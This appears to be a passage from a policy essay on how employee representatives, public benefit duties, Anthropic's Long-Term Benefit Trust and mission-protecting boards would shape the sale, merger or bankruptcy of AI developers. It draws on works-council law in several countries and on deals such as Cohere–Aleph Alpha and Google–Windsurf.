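The parent group of the software company Micro Focus decided on a worldwide reorganisation that would cut 12 Dutch jobs. Micro Focus involved its works council too late, then paused its talks with the affected employees to correct this. After two meetings and several rounds of written questions, the council advised against the cuts in October 2024, but the company went ahead (Ploum's *Informing the works council during the consultation process*). The Enterprise Chamber ruled in the council's favour because the company had relied on the group's global plan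 without explaining its effects in the Netherlands (van Toledo, 2025, *A look back at Dutch co-determination law in 2025*). An American buyer of a Dutch AI developer would face the same requirement to explain the local effects of a global plan.

Dutch councils also have some control over employee share schemes, which matter a great deal at AI companies. In 2025 a court refused to let a company end its staff share plan without the council's consent, even though the foreign parent had made the decision. But in another case that year, an appeals court allowed a company to replace guaranteed bonuses with discretionary share awards after an American takeover, reasoning that the scheme's purpose and the eligible groups had stayed the same.

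### France and the United Kingdom

In France, employees elect a social and economic committee, which has a say on economic decisions in companies with at least 50 employees (DGT's *Le CSE en 117 Questions-Réponses* (2020)). The committee can appoint an accountant to examine a merger, a takeover bid or mass redundancies (French Business Law's *Article L2315-92*). According to DREETS Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes' *Prérogatives économiques et financières* (2023), the employer pays 80 per cent of the cost for a merger or takeover bid and the committee pays the rest from its own budget. The employer pays the full cost for mass redundancies and for anyone the committee hires to help look for a buyer. If the committee can't afford its share, the employer generally covers that too (French Business Law's *Article L2315-80*).

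The accountant has good access to the company's figures but less access to its staff. In June 2023 France's highest civil court ruled that a committee's accountant could not interview staff without the employer's agreement. That case concerned a review of social policy, but the same limit would be a serious handicap in the sale of an AI developer. Company accounts can show whether a buyer can afford to keep the safety team, but the team's engineers are more likely to know whether the buyer could run the model safely.

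French committees usually have one month to give an opinion, or two if they use an expert. If they miss the deadline, the law counts their opinion as negative, and the company can go ahead. Two months would be three-quarters of the 80 days that Character.AI expects its bankruptcy to take from filing to closing the sale.

In the United Kingdom, employees of a listed company can have their opinion of a takeover bid published. The Takeover Panel (2023), which regulates such bids, has a rule on sending bid announcements to employee representatives as well as shareholders. The target company must tell the representatives that they can give a written opinion on how the bid would affect jobs. If they send it in time, the company must publish it with the board's response to the bid (LexisNexis' *Employee representatives' opinion meaning*). The company also pays for publication and for the advice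 the representatives need to check their facts.

Shareholders can read the employees' opinion and still accept the highest price. The rules also don't cover most private companies, which include most AI start-ups. The London AI company DeepMind, for example, was privately owned when Google bought it in 2014, so its staff had no right to publish an opinion. British law requires consultation when a business moves to a new employer, but usually not when a buyer takes over the shares, because the employer stays the same (theHRDIRECTOR's *Amendments to the Takeover Code proposed*).

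### The United States

American employees have no general right to learn about a sale before it happens. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires companies with at least 100 full-time employees to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff, but not of the sale itself. Companies can give less notice in some emergencies. A company that doesn't give the required notice can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits. Character.AI, with 86 employees, was below the federal threshold. Employees who resign to join a buyer also don't count as laid off.

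Unionised employees can do more. Under the Supreme Court's 1981 decision in *First National Maintenance*, a company can close part of its business for economic reasons without bargaining over the decision, but it must bargain over effects such as severance pay. A buyer who hires most of a unionised workforce generally has to negotiate with the union but doesn't have to accept its existing contract.

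A union can also use a regulator's review of a sale to win concessions from the buyer. When Microsoft was trying to buy the video game company Activision Blizzard in 2022, the Communications Workers of America had doubts about the deal. That June, Microsoft promised to stay neutral if Activision's employees wanted to unionise, and the union then told the Federal Trade Commission that it supported the purchase. The union had leverage because Microsoft needed the government's approval. Unions are rare at AI developers, however, so few employees there could use this tactic.

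Section 1113 of the Bankruptcy Code stops a bankrupt company from simply cancelling its union contract. The company must propose only the changes it needs to reorganise, share the relevant information and negotiate in good faith. The judge can end the contract only if the union has refused the proposal without good cause and fairness clearly favours ending it. Section 1114 gives similar protection to retirees' health and life insurance. Their union normally represents them, but a judge can appoint a committee of retirees instead, and the estate pays the committee's lawyers. Young AI companies have few retirees, so section 1114 is of little use to their staff.

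Employees without a union mostly take part in a bankruptcy as creditors. Unpaid wages from the 180 days before the filing rank ahead of ordinary unsecured debts, up to $17,150 per person, and employees' shares rank last.

| | Notice of a sale | Information | Paid advisers | Hearing | Power to block or sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Before a takeover | Documents on buyers, except trade secrets | Consultant for major changes, above 300 staff | With management | Can force compensation, no veto |
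| Netherlands | Before the decision | Reasons and effects on staff | Yes | With management, then in court | A court can stop the decision |
| France | Before the decision | Through an accountant | 80 to 100 per cent of the cost | With management | Can sue over a faulty consultation |
| UK, listed target | When a bid is announced | The bidder's published plans | Help with checking the opinion | Written opinion to shareholders | No veto |
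| US, no union | None, only notice of mass layoffs | None | None | None as employees | Can sue over missed layoff notice |
| US, with a union | In time to bargain over effects | What the union needs to bargain | Only for a retirees' committee in bankruptcy | Bargaining | No veto over the sale |

### Aleph Alpha

The takeover of Aleph Alpha, a German AI developer, is a good test case for these laws. The Canadian company Cohere announced the deal on April 24, 2026, as a merger, though it is in effect an acquisition. Aleph Alpha's shareholders were to get one Cohere share for every nine of their own, and the combined company would be worth about $20 billion (The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*). The German and Canadian governments supported the deal.

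Press reports and company announcements about the deal do not mention a works council. It is unclear whether Aleph Alpha's employees have elected one, so the omission is not evidence that management ignored one. A European sale of an AI developer with known works council involvement would be better evidence, but no such case is well documented.

If there is a council, its rights depend heavily on the size of the company. In January Aleph Alpha planned to cut 50 of its 350 jobs (Eurofound (2026)). With 350 employees, a council could have hired a consultant to examine the cuts, but the remaining 300 would have been one short of the number required. If all 350 worked at a single site, staff cuts alone would have to reach 15 per cent before a compensation plan could be imposed, and 50 jobs is about 14 per cent. By October the company had about 200 staff at four sites, according to dpa-AFX's *Souveräne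 KI made in Germany*, though the two counts may not cover the same people. That is still enough for a finance committee, but not for the consultant.

Employees do have a public statement from Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, who said in June that he wanted to keep Aleph Alpha's talent in Germany and make the country Cohere's second headquarters (dpa-AFX's *Cohere-Chef* (2026)). In September, when the companies signed their agreement, Cohere (2026) repeated its commitment to invest in both countries and announced governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty. These commitments matter most to governments that want control over their data and technology. A works council could have asked for a written limit on layoffs, but the buyer would not have had to agree.

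### A seat on the board

Board seats give employees a vote on the decision, which consultation does not. German companies with more than 500 employees usually have to give a third of the seats on their supervisory board, which oversees the managers, to employee representatives. Above 2,000 employees, the share is half, but shareholders can choose the chair, who has a casting vote. Aleph Alpha is too small for either rule.

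The clearest study of these seats uses a change in German law. Until August 1994, all stock corporations had to reserve a third of their supervisory board for employees. The change exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but not existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, 2021) compares companies that incorporated shortly before and shortly after the change. It also checks for trends among limited liability companies, which the change did not affect. Employee seats had no detectable effect on wages and no clear effect on profits. Companies with employee directors invested more in buildings and equipment and outsourced less work.

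This is strong evidence against the fear that employee directors deter investment. It is less informative about large AI companies, because the firms studied were mostly small and employees held only a third of the board seats.

The evidence is less favourable for boards where employees hold half the seats. *Capital, Labor, and the Firm*, by Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid (2004), found that large German companies with such boards were worth 31 per cent less on the stock market than those where employees had a third of the seats. The legal threshold depends on company size, so some of the gap may reflect other differences between larger and smaller companies. *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism*, by E. Han Kim, Ernst Maug and Christoph Schneider (2018), followed German workplaces through downturns in their industries. Where employees had half the seats, skilled workers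 were protected from layoffs and accepted wages 3.3 per cent lower in return, but unskilled workers were not protected.

Research in the Nordic countries found that employee representation had little effect, good or bad. In Norway, Christine Blandhol, Magne Mogstad and colleagues (2020) found that companies with employee directors paid more, but mainly because they were larger and more unionised. Finland gave employees of companies with at least 150 staff a right to representation in 1991. *Voice at Work* (Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) compared companies on either side of that threshold before and after the law. The right did not affect how many people quit, and it brought at most small benefits for job security, health and pay. Interviews suggested that representatives mainly helped employees and management share information.

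None of these studies measured whether employee directors stopped a bad sale or made a dangerous product safer. The German finding on skilled workers suggests that employee directors mostly protect the people who elect them, and not all of those. A director elected by AI engineers would probably protect engineers' jobs, but users and future victims would still need someone else to represent them. In a takeover by share purchase, the shareholders make the final decision to sell, so a board seat may give employees early information more than control.

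### The November 2023 letter

OpenAI's employees had no works council and no board seat when the non-profit's directors fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. Three days later, most of them signed a letter to the board threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to fire Altman. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal.

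The letter accused the directors of being unable to oversee OpenAI and of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This was a harsh thing to tell employees, but it could have been true, because a charity that exists to make AI safe may have to sacrifice its business. The non-profit controlled OpenAI partly so that its directors could make that choice.

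The employees' shares are one possible explanation for the letter. Investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of those shares and considering valuing their own stakes at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. The purchase went through in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Shares worth $1 million at the earlier price were worth about $2.8 million at the new one, and might have been worth nothing if the company had collapsed.

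But employees had other reasons to sign. The board had said only that Altman was not consistently candid with it, so staff could not judge whether safety was at stake. Many liked Altman or feared for their colleagues' jobs. Microsoft had also offered to hire everyone, and its chief technology officer publicly promised to match their pay. The offer reduced what employees would lose financially by leaving, which weakens the argument that signatories cared only about their shares, but it also made their threat to leave more credible. Nobody has published a comparison of employees with large and small shareholdings, so the letter alone doesn't show how much the money mattered.

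Dutch law requires management to ask the works council for advice, and to give its reasons, before it appoints or dismisses a director of the business. Had that law applied to this dispute, OpenAI's board would have had to explain itself to employee representatives before acting. They might have persuaded it to wait or accepted its reasons. The directors would also have lost the advantage of surprise, and they may have acted so quickly to preserve it.

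### Shares and safety

OpenAI later used employees' shares to discourage criticism. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's approach to safety, refused to sign. He said the shares were worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Altman then apologised, and OpenAI said it would not take the shares back.

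The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, several of them anonymously, asking AI companies to let staff raise safety concerns without retaliation. Far fewer people signed it than the 700 who backed Altman, though signing a letter is much easier when nearly all your colleagues and your chief executive support it. The twelve people who filed the court brief on OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 had already left the company.

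Employees with shares can still care about safety, but their representative would have a conflict of interest whenever a safer deal paid less. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests linking share awards to safety. Employees might get more shares after three years if the company meets its safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. It would be better for an outsider to measure safety, because a board that has drifted from its mission could manipulate the result. Some dangers may also take much longer than three years to appear, but few people would accept a job if they had to wait a decade for their pay.

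The penalty would also have to be large. Suppose an employee loses half of an award because of a serious accident, but the company's value has grown as much as OpenAI's did between the two share sales, from $29 billion to $80 billion. The remaining half would still be worth 38 per cent more than the whole award was at the start. An employee who expected such growth would have a strong reason to accept some risk.

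A company could instead pay staff more in cash and raise the money through bonds that penalise it for abandoning its mission. Under one proposal, the company would not have to repay the bond if it met its social goals. Under another, cheap debt would turn into shares if the founders abandoned those goals. Such bonds would probably not attract enough investors, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. For a particular deal, a simpler answer is to have staff elect a representative who holds no shares, or at least to make the representative disclose any they hold.

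### Licence-and-hire deals

The ability to leave gives the most bargaining power to the few employees a buyer most wants. When a buyer acquires a whole company, every shareholder normally has a claim to part of the price, though investors with preferred shares may be paid first. In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer agrees pay directly with the people it wants, and the company's board decides how to use the licence fee.

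Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool, agreed in 2025 to sell itself to OpenAI for about $3 billion, but the deal fell through. On July 11 Google announced that it was paying $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hiring the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder and about 40 others from the research team. Press reports said roughly half the money went to investors and half to pay packages for the people Google hired, averaging around $30 million each.

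About 250 employees stayed behind with a new chief executive and more than $100 million in the bank. Someone who owned 0.01 per cent of the company could have expected up to $300,000 from the sale to OpenAI. After the Google deal, many recent hires received no payout because they had not worked long enough to earn their shares.

Over the weekend another AI coding company, Cognition, agreed to buy what remained. It announced on July 14 that every employee would share in the proceeds and that it would waive the minimum period for earning shares. Three weeks later it laid off 30 people and offered buyouts worth nine months' pay to the other 200 or so. The employees did far better than they had expected on the Friday, but only because a second buyer, which nobody had a duty to find, wanted the product and its customers.

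Nvidia's deal with the AI chip company Groq in December 2025 shows that a buyer can treat staff more evenly. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology for a reported $20 billion and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross. According to Axios, about nine in ten employees were to join Nvidia. They would get cash for their vested shares and Nvidia stock for their unvested ones, and people who stayed at Groq would also be paid. Nvidia had reason to be generous because it wanted nearly the whole workforce.

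| Deal | Staff the buyer hired | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Character.AI, 2024 | About 30 of 130, including both founders | Stayed with a company that stopped building its own large models |
| Google and Windsurf, 2025 | About 40 | About 250 joined Cognition, which soon made cuts |
| Nvidia and Groq, 2025 | About 90 per cent | Remained at Groq and were to share in the payout |
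| Disney and Character.AI, 2026 | 66 of 86 | About 20 remained while the company sold its app in bankruptcy |

Character.AI's two deals show how the employees who stay can bear the risk. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 for a licence and hired the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Two years later the company was bankrupt, so any shares the remaining employees still held are probably worthless. There is no public information on what Disney paid the people it hired or whether the 20 who remained got anything extra.

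Dutch law covers deals like Google's with Windsurf better than Delaware law, which probably doesn't give even shareholders a vote on many of them. A Dutch works council has a right to advise on any lasting collaboration with another company and on any significant reduction in the business, and the Windsurf deal would probably count as at least one of these. If Windsurf had been a Dutch company with a works council, management would have had to consult the council before deciding, and to wait a month before going ahead if it rejected the council's advice. The council could have used that time to ask for earlier share payouts, severance pay and enough engineers to keep the product safe.

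But the council could delay only the licence. The 40 people Google wanted could have resigned the next day, subject to their notice periods, and taken most of the company's value with them. If the council had pushed for too much, it might then have lost the licence fee as well.

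## Directors and trustees appointed to protect a mission

Founders and investors sometimes write a duty, a reserved board seat or a veto into a company's charter or a contract, and give it to people who are supposed to put a mission first. OpenAI's non-profit, with its safety committee, is one example. These protectors can have more power than any works council, because a charter can give them control of the board. But a Dutch works council's rights come from statute, whether or not the owners like them, while the people who wrote a protector's terms can often rewrite them, and outsiders usually can't go to court to enforce them.

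### The duty of a public benefit corporation

The simplest way to protect a mission is to place a duty on the ordinary directors, without appointing a separate protector. Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. Section 365 of its corporation law requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. Directors satisfy the duty if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision and don't choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. A board that considers a report on users' privacy and then decides to sell their data has probably complied.

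A PBC must report on its progress towards its mission at least once every two years, but no law requires an independent audit, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*

Under Section 367, shareholders can sue over the balancing duty only if together they own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares or, if the shares are listed on a stock exchange, a stake worth at least $2 million. Users, employees without shares and people injured by a product can't sue under this section, although the directors are supposed to weigh their interests.

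Anthropic's public offering changed who can sue to enforce its mission. In May 2026 private investors valued the company at $965 billion, so the 2 per cent stake needed to sue was worth about $19 billion. Since the offering closed on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026), $2 million of shares has been enough, or about 22,500 shares at that day's closing price. Many early employees probably hold that much, and a campaign group could buy it or find a few sympathetic investors to pool their shares. OpenAI's shares are not listed, so a plaintiff there would need 2 per cent of $1.25 trillion, or $25 billion.

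Getting into court is much easier than winning, though. The test for directors is lenient, and judges have decided very few cases on PBCs.

The PBC form matters more when a company is for sale. Under the Delaware Supreme Court's 1986 *Revlon* decision, directors of an ordinary Delaware company who decide to sell control for cash must generally seek the best price reasonably available. CNA reports that a Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that a PBC's directors do not have to seek the best price. In the earlier example, where a careful developer bids $6 billion for model weights and a reckless one bids $7 billion, the directors of a solvent PBC could take the lower bid without breaching their duty to shareholders.

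Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, makes a similar comparison with Twitter, whose directors had to choose between selling to Elon Musk at a high price and resisting him. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors might have had to consider more than the price, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which summarises a CTV News report. But a PBC's directors can also choose the $7 billion, and the people it would harm can't challenge that choice.

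### How xAI dropped the form

A company can also stop being a PBC. Delaware used to require a two-thirds shareholder vote for this, but since 2020 approval by the board and an ordinary majority of shareholders has been enough.

Musk's xAI began in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation. It had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was accusing OpenAI in his first lawsuit of abandoning its mission. xAI did not announce the change, which became widely known only when CNBC reported it in August 2025. When SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, xAI no longer had a public-benefit duty for SpaceX to take over or negotiate away.

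Nobody outside the company had a right to notice of the charter change. The people directors had to consider under the old charter could not have objected even if they had known. A mission that depends only on the charter is weak mainly because shareholders who find it inconvenient can vote to remove it.

### Who sits on Anthropic's trust

In 2023, Anthropic added a separate body to protect its mission. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent group of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They hold a special Class T stock, which has no claim on profits but lets them elect directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the number of directors they could elect was to increase gradually. They can now elect four of the seven.

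Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that they serve one-year terms and can stay indefinitely. Anthropic says the trustees consult the company about new appointments. The public and groups that the company's technology might harm have no part in the choice.

In October 2026 the trust had four members and one empty seat. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists them:

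- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security.

Anthropic's trustees are distinguished and independent enough to disagree with the company, but none is best known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who mainly choose directors may not need to understand a model evaluation, but they do need to know when a director has misread one.

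### What the public offering changed

The trust alone decides three of Anthropic's seven board seats. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before it sold shares to the public, gives the trust "generally" the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. For the fourth seat, however, the trust nominates the director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove them. HeadTopics reports that the founders are expected to control that committee, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on it, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

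The founders' position became stronger. Before the offering, common shareholders elected two directors and the main outside investors elected one. Now a general vote of shareholders elects all three. A single new share, Class F, carries 50.1 per cent of that vote and belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders, so they can fill the three seats even if every other shareholder objects. The founders decide by majority how to vote the share. If there is no majority, its votes are generally divided in the same proportions as those of the public's shares.

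According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a 450-day period begins after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at Anthropic. When it ends, the company buys back the founders' share for nothing. Public shareholders would then elect the three directors. The trust would keep its seats because its own share has no expiry date.

Employees other than the founders get a fifth class of stock, Class E, which votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Shareholders could already override the trustees under the 2023 design, which let a large enough majority change the trust without their consent. But employees are an odd choice to check a safety trust. Most of OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman when the directors fired him. If Anthropic's trustees removed a popular chief executive, they would have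 to expect similar opposition from employees, who would also have a formal vote.

Without an override, trustees who became incompetent or stopped caring about the mission could keep control of the trust forever, because they choose their own successors. But the people who can override them also have money at stake in the trustees' decisions.

### What the trustees can see and do

The trustees appoint directors and give advice, but they don't run Anthropic or set its strategy. They can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), so they would have to elect directors willing to do it. Those directors owe duties to the company as a whole and don't take orders from the trust.

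The charter that applied shortly before the offering gives the best account of the trust's right to information. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), it required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. This trigger is well chosen because it covers the sale of a single capable model, which the notice that OpenAI owes California doesn't clearly cover.

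Notice helps the trustees only if they have time and people to investigate. As of early October, the trust agreement was not public, nor was a second agreement that may restrict which directors the trust can appoint. Outsiders could not tell how many days' notice the trustees would get, whether they could demand documents, or whether Anthropic would pay for them to hire their own engineers and lawyers.

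The trust also loses influence when it leaves a seat empty. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not filled the seat by October 7. For about five months, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, so it lacked the trust-appointed majority that Anthropic presents as its main safeguard. The pre-offering charter let the chief executive break a tie.

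Nobody represents the trust's intended beneficiary, humanity, if the trustees neglect their job, because only the company and large groups of long-standing shareholders can sue over the trust. An attorney general has fewer grounds to intervene than at OpenAI, because no charity controls Anthropic. The new $2 million threshold doesn't help either, because it applies to the directors' balancing duty and the trustees are not directors.

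### The trust in a sale, a merger or a bankruptcy

Anthropic's board and then a majority of its voting stock must approve a merger. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of general votes, so they can normally stop a merger, and the trust's four directors can stop one at the board if they all vote together. If the fourth director sides with the three elected by shareholders, the board approves the deal by four votes to three, even if the trust replaces its other three directors the same day. The fourth director would therefore decide any sale on which the founders and the trustees disagreed.

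A hostile buyer could not take control by buying every share on the stock market, because it would still lack both the founders' share and the trust's. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that the structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

| Event | Who decides | What the trust can do |
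|---|---|---|
| Merger or sale of the whole company | The board, then shareholders | Its directors can refuse if all four agree |
| Licence-and-hire deal | Probably the board alone | Its directors can refuse the licence but can't stop staff from leaving |
| Loan secured on the model weights | The board | Its directors can refuse the loan, but the trust has little say if the lender later seizes the weights |
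| Section 363 sale | The board proposes, the judge decides | Its directors help to choose the buyer, and the trust can be heard as a shareholder |
| Reorganisation plan | Creditors vote, the judge confirms | It can be heard, but the plan can cancel its share |

The loan is the easiest of these to overlook because it doesn't look like a sale. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand at Anthropic in October, and the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private share sale alongside it. But Zinner puts its long-term commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. If its revenue fell far short, lenders might ask for the weights as security, and the trust's directors would have more bargaining power at that point than at any time afterwards.

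In a bankruptcy, the directors would normally stay in charge at first, with a new duty to preserve value for creditors. They could recommend a careful buyer, but if its bid was lower, they would have to defend the choice to a judge. The trust could also address the judge, because the Bankruptcy Code lets shareholders be heard and the trust's one share qualifies even though it carries no claim on profits. The bankruptcy estate would not normally pay the trust's lawyers. If the judge replaced management with a bankruptcy trustee, the directors would lose control of the sale.

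If the trust approved a merger in which another company bought Anthropic, the trust's share in Anthropic would probably turn into cash or shares in the buyer, as the shares of an acquired company usually do. The trustees would have no seat on the buyer's board unless they had negotiated one. Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream company, shows what such a bargain can look like.

### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

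Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for $326 million. The merger agreement set up an independent board at the new subsidiary, and most of its members came from the Ben & Jerry's side. Each departing member appoints a successor, much as Anthropic's trustees do. According to *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025), the board received exclusive authority to preserve the brand and its social mission. Unilever kept control of the finances and day-to-day operations. The board could sue Unilever for breaking the agreement, reportedly at Unilever's expense.

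The agreement was strong on paper. It gave the board money for lawyers and the right to act on a defined subject, and board members did not depend on Unilever for reappointment. It also worked without a lawsuit for more than 20 years, partly because the company's activism helped sell ice cream.

The first lawsuit began in July 2022. A year earlier, Ben & Jerry's had announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to the local licensee, who could keep selling there under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. The board argued that this decision belonged to it and asked a federal judge in New York to block the arrangement. The judge refused in August because the board had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The board also accused Unilever of freezing its members' pay to put pressure on them. The two sides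 settled in December. According to a later complaint by Ben & Jerry's, Unilever agreed to respect the board's role and to pay $5 million for donations to human rights groups.

Despite the settlement, Ben & Jerry's sued again in November 2024, saying that Unilever had stopped it from speaking publicly about the war in Gaza and had threatened to abolish the board. In March 2025 it added that Unilever had decided to remove Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, without consulting the board, which the agreement required it to do.

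Meanwhile, Unilever was separating its ice cream business into a new listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Ben & Jerry's founders wanted to buy the brand back, but it was not for sale. Unilever completed the split in December 2025, before there was a judgment in the second lawsuit. That month Magnum introduced new governance rules for Ben & Jerry's, including a nine-year limit on board service that made the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other long-serving members ineligible to stay.

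Writing before the split, Van den Hoek found that the independent board's control over its own membership had been surprisingly resilient, far more so than Unilever's promises about its own conduct. The first 25 years fit that view, but the events of December 2025 count against it, because the new parent changed the membership without abolishing the board. An owner that decides who is eligible to serve can change the board without first settling any disagreement about the mission.

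The dispute also shows how little a court can do in the time a deal takes. By the time the judge ruled in 2022, the Israeli business had changed hands, and he decided only that the board could wait, not who was right about the occupied territories. A similar board at an AI developer might go to court to stop a new owner from releasing a model without its safeguards. It would probably have a better argument that the harm could not be undone, because nobody can recall copied weights.

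A contract like this could fail in bankruptcy, because a bankrupt company can abandon many of its contracts and leave the other side with a claim for money. A judge would struggle to value a broken promise about a mission, so a board that existed only by contract could end up with a small unsecured claim or nothing. The trust's share in Anthropic is safer in one respect, since it remains in place until a reorganisation plan cancels it.

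### Do special structures constrain anyone?

Gad Weiss, a fellow at New York University's law school, doubts that structures like these do much. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), Weiss argues that they must change what a company does about safety without driving away the money and staff it needs to develop the technology well. Weiss thinks the best-known examples struggle to do either.

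A trustee may hold the votes while someone else has leverage through control of the computing power, cash or knowledge that the company can't do without. Suppose the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust wanted to delay a model for six months. Revenue would fall, but the company would still owe its suppliers the $70 billion or so due within a year. Even if nobody threatened them, the directors might release the model because they decided that a late and poorer company would do less for safety than one that released on time.

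After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent, in shares with no general vote, and both sell it computing capacity. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with equipment, offers loans to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares on November 20. The suppliers' contracts cover, among other things, what happens if Anthropic misses its rent. Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to apply pressure. Under Weiss's argument a supplier wouldn't need to, because the directors can see from the contracts what it is entitled to do.

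Weiss also says that managers may make unsafe decisions because they put profit first or because they fail to notice the danger. Outsiders with no shares help with the first problem but can make the second worse, since they know less about the product than the people who built it. The Hugging Face incident looks more like the second kind, at least at the start, because OpenAI's staff saw a warning and misjudged it. A director with no shares who read a monthly report would probably not have done better.

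Caps on investors' profits, which OpenAI used until 2025, are also seen as weak protection for a mission. Large technology companies often invest to gain early access to a model or to sell it computing power, and a cap on their shares doesn't limit either benefit. A cap can even make investors less willing to wait for safety work. Suppose that launching now would certainly return 8 times an investment's cost, while two more years of safety work would bring a one-in-three chance of 30 times and otherwise nothing. An investor without a cap should prefer to wait, because the expected return is 10 times the cost. A cap of 15 times reduces that expected return to 5, so the same investor would prefer to launch.

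Weiss thinks the PBC form solves a problem that hardly exists. Directors of ordinary companies can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly say it will pay off in the long run, and courts rarely question them. That is right for most decisions, but Weiss underrates the sale of the company, when ordinary directors must seek the best price and PBC directors, after the 2026 ruling, do not have to.

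The claim about cost is the easiest to check and has held up worst. Anthropic's public offering was the largest ever, and investors bought its shares although a trust elects most of the board and the founders can outvote everyone else. Anthropic also disclosed in its prospectus that the mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. The structure may still have had a cost, because nobody knows what investors would have paid for the same company without a trust. Weiss also writes about AI start-ups in general, and investors might not accept such a structure from a small one with a weaker product.

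Fried and Reiter went further in 2026, arguing that appointed protectors can harm both a company's investors and its mission. The attempt to dismiss Altman illustrates how this can happen. Three of the four directors who voted to fire him held no shares in OpenAI, so they had no money at stake. If he had not returned, most of the staff might have followed him to Microsoft, and the investors' holdings might have become worthless. The work would then have continued at a company whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission, and the non-profit would have lost control of the research.

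This objection is serious when protectors have only one drastic power. It is weaker when they can also ask for documents, insist on a delay or refuse a particular buyer, because using those powers doesn't put the whole company at risk. The opposite danger is that protectors never use their powers. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, thinks the real test for Anthropic will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The trust's directors are not publicly known to have outvoted Anthropic's management so far. That could mean the managers have behaved well or that the trustees have not looked closely enough, and outsiders have no right to find out which.

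## Proposals tested on three hypothetical deals

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's non-profit get their powers from documents that each company negotiated for itself. Several writers would put protections in legislation instead, so that a company could not bargain them away. Their proposals range from a compulsory safety committee to government ownership. Most of the proposals address day-to-day management or a market crash rather than a sale, so what each would do in a deal is not obvious.

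### A safety committee on every board

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose that states change their corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a board committee on AI safety. They model it on the audit committee of a listed American company, which oversees the accounts and handles whistleblowers' complaints. They studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and concluded that the companies' unusual structures had not prevented the usual boardroom conflicts.

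The safety committee would have three independent directors, all experts on AI safety. It would take advice from inside and outside the company, recommend safety rules to the full board and require regular audits. The start-up would bear the cost, which Fan and Nguyen accept is a burden on young companies that need their cash, but they think the danger justifies it.

The duty would apply to an AI start-up whether or not it had a bidder, so the committee would already know the business when one appeared. The committee's main weakness is that it could only make recommendations and would have to persuade the other directors, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. Fan and Nguyen also describe safety as a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders", so a member who opposed a profitable sale could not cite a separate duty to users or future victims.

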